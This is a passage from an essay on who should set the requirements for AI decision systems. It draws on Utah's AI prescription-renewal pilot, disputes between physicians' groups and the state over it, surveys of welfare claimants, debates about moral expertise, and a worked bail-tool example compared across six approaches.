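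The state set a stricter test for another company, Legion. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system in more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests before they can stop checking renewals in advance, and in more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 before they can check only a sample. If the state measured agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic would not pass this test. Utah has nonetheless gone further with other systems. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved a system that will write first prescriptions for acne, initially under physicians' review.

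### How medical groups responded

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that renewals were "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners" because each one requires a fresh clinical assessment. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. The state refused, pointing out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

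This is close to a typical dispute over jurisdiction. The state calls renewals routine administrative work, the board calls them clinical work, and the classification largely determines who may do them. The dispute is also partly factual. The AI and the physician agreed that a physician should handle 193 of every 1,000 requests, so about a fifth of renewals were not routine. This supports the board's warning, but it also suggests that the system can identify many of the cases that need a doctor, which weakens the argument that a doctor must see every case.

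The board's phrase covers more than physicians. Three of the 11 who signed were physician assistants, members of a younger profession that now does some work once reserved for physicians. National associations have been more protective. The American Medical Association has long campaigned against "scope creep", its term for laws that let nurses, pharmacists and others do more without a physician. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The association makes the same objection to software as to pharmacists, as Abbott's theory predicts, although it may sincerely believe that both are less safe.

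The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, took a more conditional position. It opposes renewals without a physician "unless and until" independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. It correctly notes that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not establish safety, and asks for studies of missed problems and wrong refusals. Evidence could meet these demands, but the College also requires "appropriate physician oversight". The pilot could eventually satisfy that condition if it means checking samples, but no evidence would be enough if it means approving each renewal, because the AI would never be allowed to act alone.

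The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also called for suspension. This is some evidence that people outside the profession share the board's concerns, though the first of the group's three signers was a physician and it told the state to defer to the board on medical questions. The group also asked for records of when clinicians reject the AI's recommendations. Such records would expose physicians who approve every recommendation, so a profession that only wanted to keep the work would have little reason to want them.

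### Liability, and who should carry it

Physicians have their own reasons for wanting to understand and control these systems. Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians about an imaginary program, described in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, that estimated a patient's risk of a blood clot in the lungs. Physicians who understood the program's output and could explain it to patients were more likely to trust it, and 88 percent preferred an explainable system when no loss of accuracy was mentioned. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* suggests that physicians differ from patients partly because an opaque system changes the physician's role, while patients already depend on someone else's judgement. Physicians are also often accountable for the result and may want to be able to explain it.

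Specialists interviewed for *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* also linked explanation to trust and mentioned liability. But two of them called explainability overrated and said it would reduce performance, so the demand for it isn't universal even within medicine.

Doctors have reason to fear being sued if they reject an AI's advice. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3 percent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleeding. The latter share fell to 48.8 percent when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Evidence about an AI's error rate may therefore be a better defence for the doctor than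 an account of the AI's reasoning.

A law can deal with liability without reserving medical decisions to physicians. Utah's AI office published a draft bill in November 2026 that would presume a clinician had met the standard of care if nothing about the system could reasonably have revealed its mistake. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, patients could sue the developer, or anyone else who controls the system, as they would a health care provider. This would remove one of the main arguments for requiring a physician in every decision, which is that nobody would otherwise be answerable. It might also satisfy some of the Danish patients who wanted a physician to be responsible.

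Nonalgorithmic reports that the draft also defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output before it reaches the patient, with the authority to reject it. Checking samples doesn't count, and neither does review by someone with too many cases or too little time. The later phases of Doctronic's pilot would therefore count as autonomous, which the bill allows only under a temporary agreement with the state. Physicians' groups' responses to the draft will help show whether they are protecting patients or their profession. A group worried about patients should welcome both the limits on hurried reviews and the developer's liability, even though the limits would mean more work for its members and the liability would make their signatures less necessary.

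### Others with something to gain

Auditors and software companies, like physicians, can benefit from rules about AI decisions. New York City requires yearly audits of hiring programs, which gives auditors paying customers. Companies that sell explanation software benefit from a legal duty to explain decisions, even if the explanations don't help anyone catch errors. These businesses therefore have a reason to exaggerate what audits and explanations achieve, though that doesn't show they brought about the laws.

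Developers and insurers gain when the law does not reserve medical decisions to physicians. An insurer saves money if software can refuse claims without a clinician, and Doctronic's costs will fall when it no longer needs a physician for each prescription renewal. After physicians judged some of the system's referrals too cautious, one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients who are running out of medicine, but it would also let the company complete more renewals without a doctor.

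Opponents of physicians' control use the language of professional interest. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what clinical AI may do. The institute says this would keep "professional turf wars" out of safety decisions, and it also promotes the bill as giving investors certainty. The supermajority requirement would protect AI companies from justified restrictions as well as unjustified ones.

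### How AI practitioners and the public differ

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch and colleagues, 2022), a survey from Microsoft, compared a representative sample of 743 American adults with 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. The practitioners rated responsible-AI values as less important than the public did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if experts were imposing their own priorities on the public. According to *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), the public and the crowdworkers emphasised safety, privacy and performance, while practitioners were more likely to put fairness, inclusiveness and dignity first.

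The practitioners could have given lower ratings out of self-interest, since they would have to do the extra work, or from experience, if they know that some of these values are hard to build into a system or matter little in the ones they make. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, but they make it unlikely that practitioners are responsible for demanding rules that the public doesn't want. The public's emphasis on performance fits the surveys in which laypeople put accuracy first.

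The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a much larger gap in optimism. Fifty-six percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84 and 44 percent. Yet 57 percent of the experts and 55 percent of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and majorities of both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Pew's experts were people working on AI, not physicians or ethicists, and most would have a professional stake in its success. Their answers show that people can be enthusiastic about a technology and still want limits on it, but they don't show which limits these experts would choose.

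### What an interested motive can and can't show

Physicians earn more if the law lets only them prescribe, but whether such a law protects patients depends on how often other people's prescriptions cause harm. Physicians' financial interest is a reason to check their claims, especially those that rest on professional judgement alone, and to ask what evidence they have left out, but not to reject a claim that someone can test. The insurers and AI companies on the other side have interests too, so a legislator who ignored every interested party would have few arguments to consider.

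A physicians-only rule would look like a benefit mainly to physicians if their review prevented little harm, someone else could do the job equally well for less money, and their associations still opposed the alternative. Public support would be weaker evidence of the rule's value if people had never heard what it cost. The history of the lobbying matters less than any of these factors, because a law that a profession wanted for selfish reasons may still save lives.

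California regulators could compare wrongful refusals before and after SB 1120, including a sample of refusals that patients never appealed, and record how long clinicians spend on each case. If clinicians approve almost every refusal in seconds and errors haven't fallen, requiring a clinician's signature protects insurers or clinicians more than patients. If clinicians catch many mistakes, the medical association's interest in the law matters little.

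Utah could go further, because it controls the conditions of the pilot. Once the system had met an agreed safety standard, the state could randomly assign eligible patients to one of three groups: automated renewal with a physician's prior approval, automated renewal without it, or ordinary renewal at a clinic. Researchers outside Doctronic could then count missed side effects, dangerous drug combinations and interruptions in treatment. A fourth group, with pharmacists checking the renewals, would test whether the benefit came from a physician or from any competent person. If physicians prevented harm that the system and the pharmacists missed, the case for reserving the work to physicians would be strong. If they didn't, and their associations still insisted on approving every renewal, it would be hard to avoid concluding that they were protecting their territory.

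## Whose priorities should set the requirements

A trial in Utah could measure how much harm physicians prevent by reviewing prescriptions, but someone would still have to judge how much delay and expense that protection is worth. Leaving that judgment to "the public" does little to resolve whose priorities should count if the people who depend on a decision want something different from everyone else, as seems to be the case with welfare benefits.

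### How claimants and other people judged welfare AI

Governments use AI to decide benefit applications faster, and some of their systems have wrongly refused applicants or accused them of fraud. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were claiming welfare. Participants imagined an application that a public servant would decide in eight weeks, while an AI program would decide it one to six weeks sooner but wrongly reject 5 to 30 percent more applicants. Participants scored each of the 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest tried to answer as someone in the other group, claimants or non-claimants, would.

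When people answered for themselves, a decision one week faster offset about 2.4 percentage points of lost accuracy. This trade-off is calculated from how strongly speed and errors each affected the scores. It doesn't show that most people would accept the AI on those terms, since someone could score every combination below 50 and still have the same trade-off. Claimants scored the AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants on average.

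An average for the whole population mostly reflects the larger group. Suppose for one combination, non-claimants average 53 and claimants average 47. If a fifth of the population are claimants, the overall average is about 52. A minister could truthfully say that the public leans towards the AI, even though claimants lean against it.

Non-claimants weren't good at correcting for this by considering what claimants want. When they answered as claimants, their scores were 6.4 points too high. When claimants answered as non-claimants, their scores were 4.8 points too low. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with 1,462 people in the United Kingdom, about half of whom received Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. This time they paid participants three pence for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Claimants' predictions were less than a point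 off on average, while non-claimants' were still 4.2 points too high. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants did better if they had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to become one.

In Britain, the gap between the groups was 5.7 points, which is small compared with the variation in individual answers. The standard deviation for one of the questions was nearly 29 points. Many claimants therefore liked the AI more than the average non-claimant did.

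In a third study, Dong and colleagues had 800 Americans choose between pairs of AI programs, with no human alternative. Claimants gave wrongful rejections about 9 percent less weight than non-claimants did, and gave speed half as much weight. Claimants were therefore not stricter about errors, although in the earlier studies they were more reluctant to let an AI decide at all. The researchers suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise, but did not ask what these were.

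The British exchange rate was 5 percentage points per week, twice the American rate. However, British participants imagined a four-week wait and Americans an eight-week wait, so a week was a quarter of the British wait and an eighth of the American one. For each 1 percent of the wait saved, both rates come to about 0.2 points of accuracy, roughly what the third study found. A government that quoted only a weekly figure could make the public look twice as tolerant of errors by choosing the British one.

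### An equal say for everyone under the rule

One answer is that the majority should decide, because a rule binds everyone in a country and nobody has a better claim than anyone else to choose it. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, sets out three families of objections to giving experts more than an equal say. Some philosophers deny that there are experts on political or ethical questions, or at least that anyone must accept another person's judgement of what is good for them. Others say that experts' interests and social backgrounds distort their view of the general interest. Still others think that institutions would corrupt even neutral experts' decisions.

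These objections are reasons against rule by experts, but they don't show that a majority will treat a minority well. In the welfare case, most voters would gain from cheaper administration, while claimants would suffer the wrongful refusals. A defender of majority rule can reply that voters decide taxes and pensions the same way, and that claimants can campaign to change people's minds. That reply assumes voters can learn what claimants want. The British results suggest that voters need to hear it from claimants themselves, because knowing a claimant or expecting to become one did not noticeably help.

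### Ethicists as moral experts

A legislator has a reason to prefer ethicists' judgements to a poll if ethicists judge right and wrong more reliably than other people do. Peter Singer made the classic case that they do in *Moral Experts* (1972), at a time when leading philosophers denied having any special knowledge of what people ought to do. Singer argued that caring about doing right isn't enough when values conflict. For example, a person deciding whether to eat meat needs facts about animals' capacity to suffer, farming methods, health and the food supply. They must also combine these facts with their moral views and guard against the bias of wanting to eat meat. Someone who knows the arguments and has ample time should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.

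The philosopher David Archard replied in 2011 that experts have knowledge other people lack, while moral philosophers build their theories on a common-sense morality that ordinary people already know and use. Christopher Cowley made a similar point about euthanasia, arguing that any educated person is familiar with the main arguments and that a philosopher who thinks one outweighs another is relying on intuition like everybody else. Gordon (2014) rejected Archard's argument in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard* and added that others should follow philosophers' advice. But Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014) point out in *Rethinking Moral Expertise* that Gordon admitted to giving no specific argument for this last claim.

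Priaulx and colleagues think both sides have confused expertise with authority. A philosopher may be better at analysing a moral argument without having any right to decide for others, and people who aren't philosophers can be good at moral judgement too. They read *Moral Experts* as never claiming that philosophers have such a right, and Singer confirmed this to them. This reading makes Singer's argument more plausible but less useful to anyone who wants ethicists to set the rules, because it supports consulting ethicists rather than giving their votes more weight.

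The evidence that ethicists have better moral judgement is also weak. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports that the vast majority of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it, but philosophers have an interest in that answer. A post on Oxford University Press's blog defends their expertise but accepts some evidence that people who teach ethics behave no better than anyone else. That is a weak objection, since a doctor who smokes can still give good advice about smoking. A stronger objection is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 finding that the order of moral cases swayed professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

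Ethicists have had the time and information that Singer thought necessary, and they still disagree about whether people are owed reasons for decisions made about them. A legislator who wanted to defer to ethicists would first have to choose a side. *The Nature and Value of Bioethics Expertise* (2014) accepts that bioethicists are more likely than others to be right, all else being equal, but finds this useful only in a fairly limited class of cases. Archard would have philosophers coach citizens instead of deciding for them. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, similarly thinks that philosophers can help people make informed choices by setting out the drawbacks of each position, which people may then weigh differently. Such help would be valuable here, because few survey respondents have considered the consequences of requiring a system to be explainable.

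### Only informed opinion

A survey answer may not express what a person values if it rests on a mistake. In *Science and democracy*, Hilligardt and Wilholt argue that citizens' preferences must be well informed to reflect their values and interests. Someone who wants AI decisions explained because she thinks explanations help doctors catch errors might change her mind if she learned how rarely they have done so in experiments. On this view, a legislator should give little weight to her first answer and more to the one she would give after hearing evidence and discussing it, as the British jurors did in 2019.

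That gives whoever chooses the evidence a great deal of power. RSA's *on tap not on top* (2019) accepts that randomly chosen citizens need experts to inform them, and asks who should pick the experts and how to keep those experts from taking over. A blog post, *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), quotes a researcher, O'Malley, saying "the choice of experts was highly significant" in such exercises. It also warns that discussion can push groups to extremes and silence minorities, and recommends having opposing sides present their cases.

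Opposing witnesses reduce the problem, but someone still has to choose which two sides they represent. The witnesses in 2019 argued for accuracy and for explanation, and none argued that human judges and doctors should keep making the decisions. Organisers could let jurors call their own witnesses, or run several juries with different witnesses and see whether the results agree.

Informed jurors are also no longer typical citizens. A voter who never heard the evidence may see no reason to accept the conclusions of 18 strangers who did. This objection doesn't apply if the jury only advises an elected legislature, but the legislature can then ignore the advice.

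### More say for the people affected

The Ada Lovelace Institute maintains that decisions about AI can't be legitimate without the views and experiences of the people it affects most. One argument for giving these people extra weight is that they suffer most of the harm from a bad rule. Another is that they know things about its effects that others find hard to guess. The welfare study supports the second argument, since non-claimants misjudged claimants' preferences even when the researchers paid them to get it right.

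However, it is often unclear who counts as affected. A bail decision affects both the defendant and anyone the defendant might harm, and they may want opposite things. A liver allocation formula affects every patient waiting for a liver, but any change to it helps some of them and harms others. Affected people also have a personal interest in the outcome, so giving defendants control of the bail rules would create a conflict of interest.

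Supporters can answer that extra weight doesn't have to mean control. Claimants might have more say over how an agency explains and corrects its refusals, which they understand best, than over how much money it pays out, which concerns every taxpayer. But the amount of extra weight can decide the result. In the invented welfare example, giving claimants and non-claimants equal weight as groups would move the average from 52 to 50, which is exactly undecided. Giving claimants slightly more weight would turn support for the AI into opposition, and somebody outside both groups would have to choose that weight.

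### Reasons and appeals as rights

All these approaches assume that some group's preferences should set the requirements. People who regard reasons and appeals as rights deny this. According to *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, citizens who impose their will on others must give them reasons they can understand. If so, a majority can't remove this duty by voting, because its authority over a person depends on fulfilling it. Courts already treat some procedures this way. A defendant is entitled to know the charges even if most people would prefer quicker trials.

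Requiring explanations may also harm people whom a more accurate but unexplainable system would have judged correctly. They can't complain, because nobody can identify them, but they have as much at stake as the person who wants reasons. A defender of the right to an explanation can reply that an error wrongs a person less if they can see and contest it. This is plausible for a refused loan, which the applicant can dispute the next day, but less so for a missed stroke.

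The right may not require a full account of each calculation. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests substitutes where individual explanations aren't feasible: published principles stating what a system will and won't do, short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and review by someone impartial. Abiri does not fully resolve how the letters could give honest reasons if nobody knows why the system decided as it did.

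Abiri's main argument also supports a right less strongly than it first appears to. Abiri argues that accuracy does not make power legitimate, because legitimacy depends on whether the people under that power recognise it as rightful. But if most people were content with an unexplained system, it would be legitimate in this sense, and a person who wanted reasons would have no complaint. A right that protects her against the majority needs a moral basis that doesn't depend on what people accept.

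Offering appeals may not make AI more popular. In the British welfare study, some participants read that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but were not significantly more willing to let the AI decide.

### Ends for citizens, means for experts

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed dividing the work between citizens and experts. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) explains that citizens are "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose society's basic aims, including the trade-offs between things they value for their own sake. Experts work out how to achieve those aims and rule out any aims that conflict with the facts. Citizens can't follow every technical argument, but economists can explain theirs to policy analysts, who explain them to politicians and journalists, who explain them to everyone else.

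Philip Kitcher defends a similar division in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). According to Brown's review, Kitcher wants citizens to defer to scientists where appropriate but holds that nobody is an expert on value judgements. Kitcher also sees that values enter the experts' work, because whether a finding is "true enough" to act on depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a statistician who declares a bail program accurate has already judged how many wrongful detentions are as bad as one crime. *Science, Values, and Citizens* (2021) accordingly includes values among the legitimate grounds on which non-experts may contest scientific claims.

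Explainability is hard to place in this division because it could be an end or a means, and whoever classifies it largely determines whether it is required. *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?* notes that people generally agree it is valuable but differ widely about why. If it is a means of catching errors, experts should decide whether to require it, and most of their experiments so far would count against it. But if giving someone reasons is part of treating them with respect, explainability is an end, and citizens should decide how many extra errors it is worth.

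Accuracy may not be an end in itself either. Patients want an accurate scan because they want to live, and they would have no use for accuracy that didn't change their treatment. Survey respondents who are asked to trade accuracy for explanation may be comparing two means without being told what either would achieve.

Legislators could avoid much of this confusion by asking citizens and experts different questions. They would ask citizens whether people are owed reasons for a decision even if giving reasons prevents no errors, and how many additional errors they would accept in order to provide them. They would ask experts only about things that experts can measure, such as whether a certain kind of explanation helps nurses notice a wrong diagnosis. A requirement could then rest on the citizens' answers, the experts' findings or both, and new evidence would change only the part that depended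 on it.

Ivanković adds that people often choose differently when the same options are worded differently, so whoever designs the question can influence which ends citizens seem to prefer. In the welfare study, for example, a faster decision may look more or less attractive depending on whether officials describe the time saved in weeks or as a share of the wait. Ivanković would extend Christiano's idea of experts to include specialists in how presentation affects choices. These specialists may help citizens get clearer questions, but they would also be another group whose work citizens need to check.

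### The same bail tool under six approaches

Suppose a county must choose between two programs that advise judges on whom to release before trial. A readable scorecard gives wrong advice on 2,000 of 10,000 defendants a year. A black box gives wrong advice on 1,700, but nobody can explain why it gave a particular defendant a certain rating. In a poll, 65 percent of residents favour the black box, but only 40 percent of those who have been arrested do. These figures are invented, and a real county would struggle to obtain the error counts.

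| Whose priorities count | What the county should do | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's equally | Use the black box | A majority against it |
| Ethicists' | No clear answer, because they disagree | Agreement among ethicists |
| Informed citizens' | Hold a citizens' jury before deciding | The jury's vote |
| Those of the people affected | Use the scorecard, if this means defendants | Counting possible victims of crime as well |
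| Nobody's, where rights are at stake | Refuse to jail anyone because of the black box | Reasons that each defendant can contest |
| Citizens' on ends, experts' on means | Ask citizens whether reasons matter in themselves, and how much | Evidence about whether reasons prevent errors |

The approaches differ most over what the 65 percent means. It settles the matter for someone who thinks everyone's vote should count equally, but for someone who wants informed opinion it only shows what people think before hearing the evidence. Informed opinion may differ, since most of the 2019 jurors wanted at least a partial explanation in criminal justice. Someone who believes people have a right to reasons would hold the same position even if support rose to 95 percent.

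A larger difference in accuracy would also affect some approaches more than others. If the black box made 1,000 fewer errors instead of 300, a jury might well accept it, and so might many defendants, since some of the avoided errors would be wrongful detentions. A strict defender of the right would still refuse. But at some point that refusal becomes hard to justify to the people the scorecard would wrongly jail, so many defenders would probably allow an exception for a large enough gain.

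The county could also use the black box only to release people. Defendants it rated safe would go home, and a judge who hadn't seen the scores would decide the other cases and give reasons. Buijsman's health insurer handles claims the same way. The arrangement suits bail better than allocating donor livers, because releasing one defendant doesn't require jailing another. It would satisfy most defenders of a right to reasons while keeping part of the gain in accuracy. However, judges would know that the program had rated none of the defendants in front of them safe, which would tell them something about the scores. The county could hide this by also sending the judge some of the defendants rated safe, but that would delay those defendants' release.

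### Procedures that combine publics and experts

*Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises an ideal procedure from Kitcher's earlier work for choosing what scientists should study. People with different preferences first learn about the subject and one another's needs, then list the issues they want to address and how much each one matters. Impartial experts estimate the chances of achieving each outcome. A neutral arbitrator uses these priorities and estimates to draft several plans, and the participants vote on them.

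A county could adapt this for its bail rules. Residents, including people who had been arrested and people who had been victims of crime, would decide how much weight to give wrongful detention, crime and a defendant's claim to an explanation. Statisticians would estimate how each program would perform on those measures, and an official with no stake in the result would draft three or four rules for the residents to vote on. The residents, rather than the statisticians, would decide how many detentions to accept to prevent one crime, without having to judge the statistics.

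Kitcher doesn't insist that anyone hold the ideal discussion, only that policy match what it would have concluded. This is a serious weakness for setting legal requirements, since officials could claim to know the conclusion without holding the discussion. A real jury may reach a worse conclusion, but people can find out what it decided. Brown complains that Kitcher "seems happy to allow elitism to reign" if the results come close enough to the ideal. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further and argues that neither Kitcher's arguments nor those usually given for democracy justify using this ideal as a standard.

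Besides surveys and juries, the Ada Lovelace Institute considers co-designed research, in which people with experience of a system help choose the questions as well as answer them. These methods work better in combination. Claimants could first help researchers find out what matters to them, a question the welfare study left open. Researchers could then survey how common those concerns are, reporting claimants' answers separately, and a jury could consider what to do about them. The institute also warns that consultation can damage trust if officials treat it as a formality, so the agency should commit in advance to publishing its reasons for accepting or rejecting what people tell it.

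### Whether public input has changed any rules

Researchers often consult the public for purposes other than setting requirements. *Publics' views on ethical challenges of artificial intelligence* (Machado, Silva and Neiva, 2023) reviewed 64 studies and recorded why the researchers had involved the public. In 33 studies, one aim was to improve innovation, and in 29 it was to build trust in or acceptance of AI. The review also cites an analysis of national AI strategies in which the public's role in governing AI was more of an afterthought than a commitment.

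There is little evidence that public input has changed a rule. Dong and colleagues say that public concern about driverless cars prompted policies on transparency and accountability, but they mention this only in passing. idw, a science news service, reports that a city suspended an AI program for welfare after criticism from advocacy groups, legal scholars and researchers. The suspension affected one city's use of one system and did not change the law, and many of the critics were experts.

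The public's influence was more direct in some of the British cases. The data protection regulator based part of its guidance on the 2019 juries' reasoning, and the review of the liver score largely met patient groups' requests. In both cases, an expert body chose which of the public's requests to adopt.

In 2020, Californians voted to keep cash bail rather than replace it with algorithmic risk assessments. The vote was binding, unlike the advice of a citizens' jury, but voters could only accept or reject the whole law. Those who wanted to end cash bail but objected to a secret formula could not ask for one they could read.
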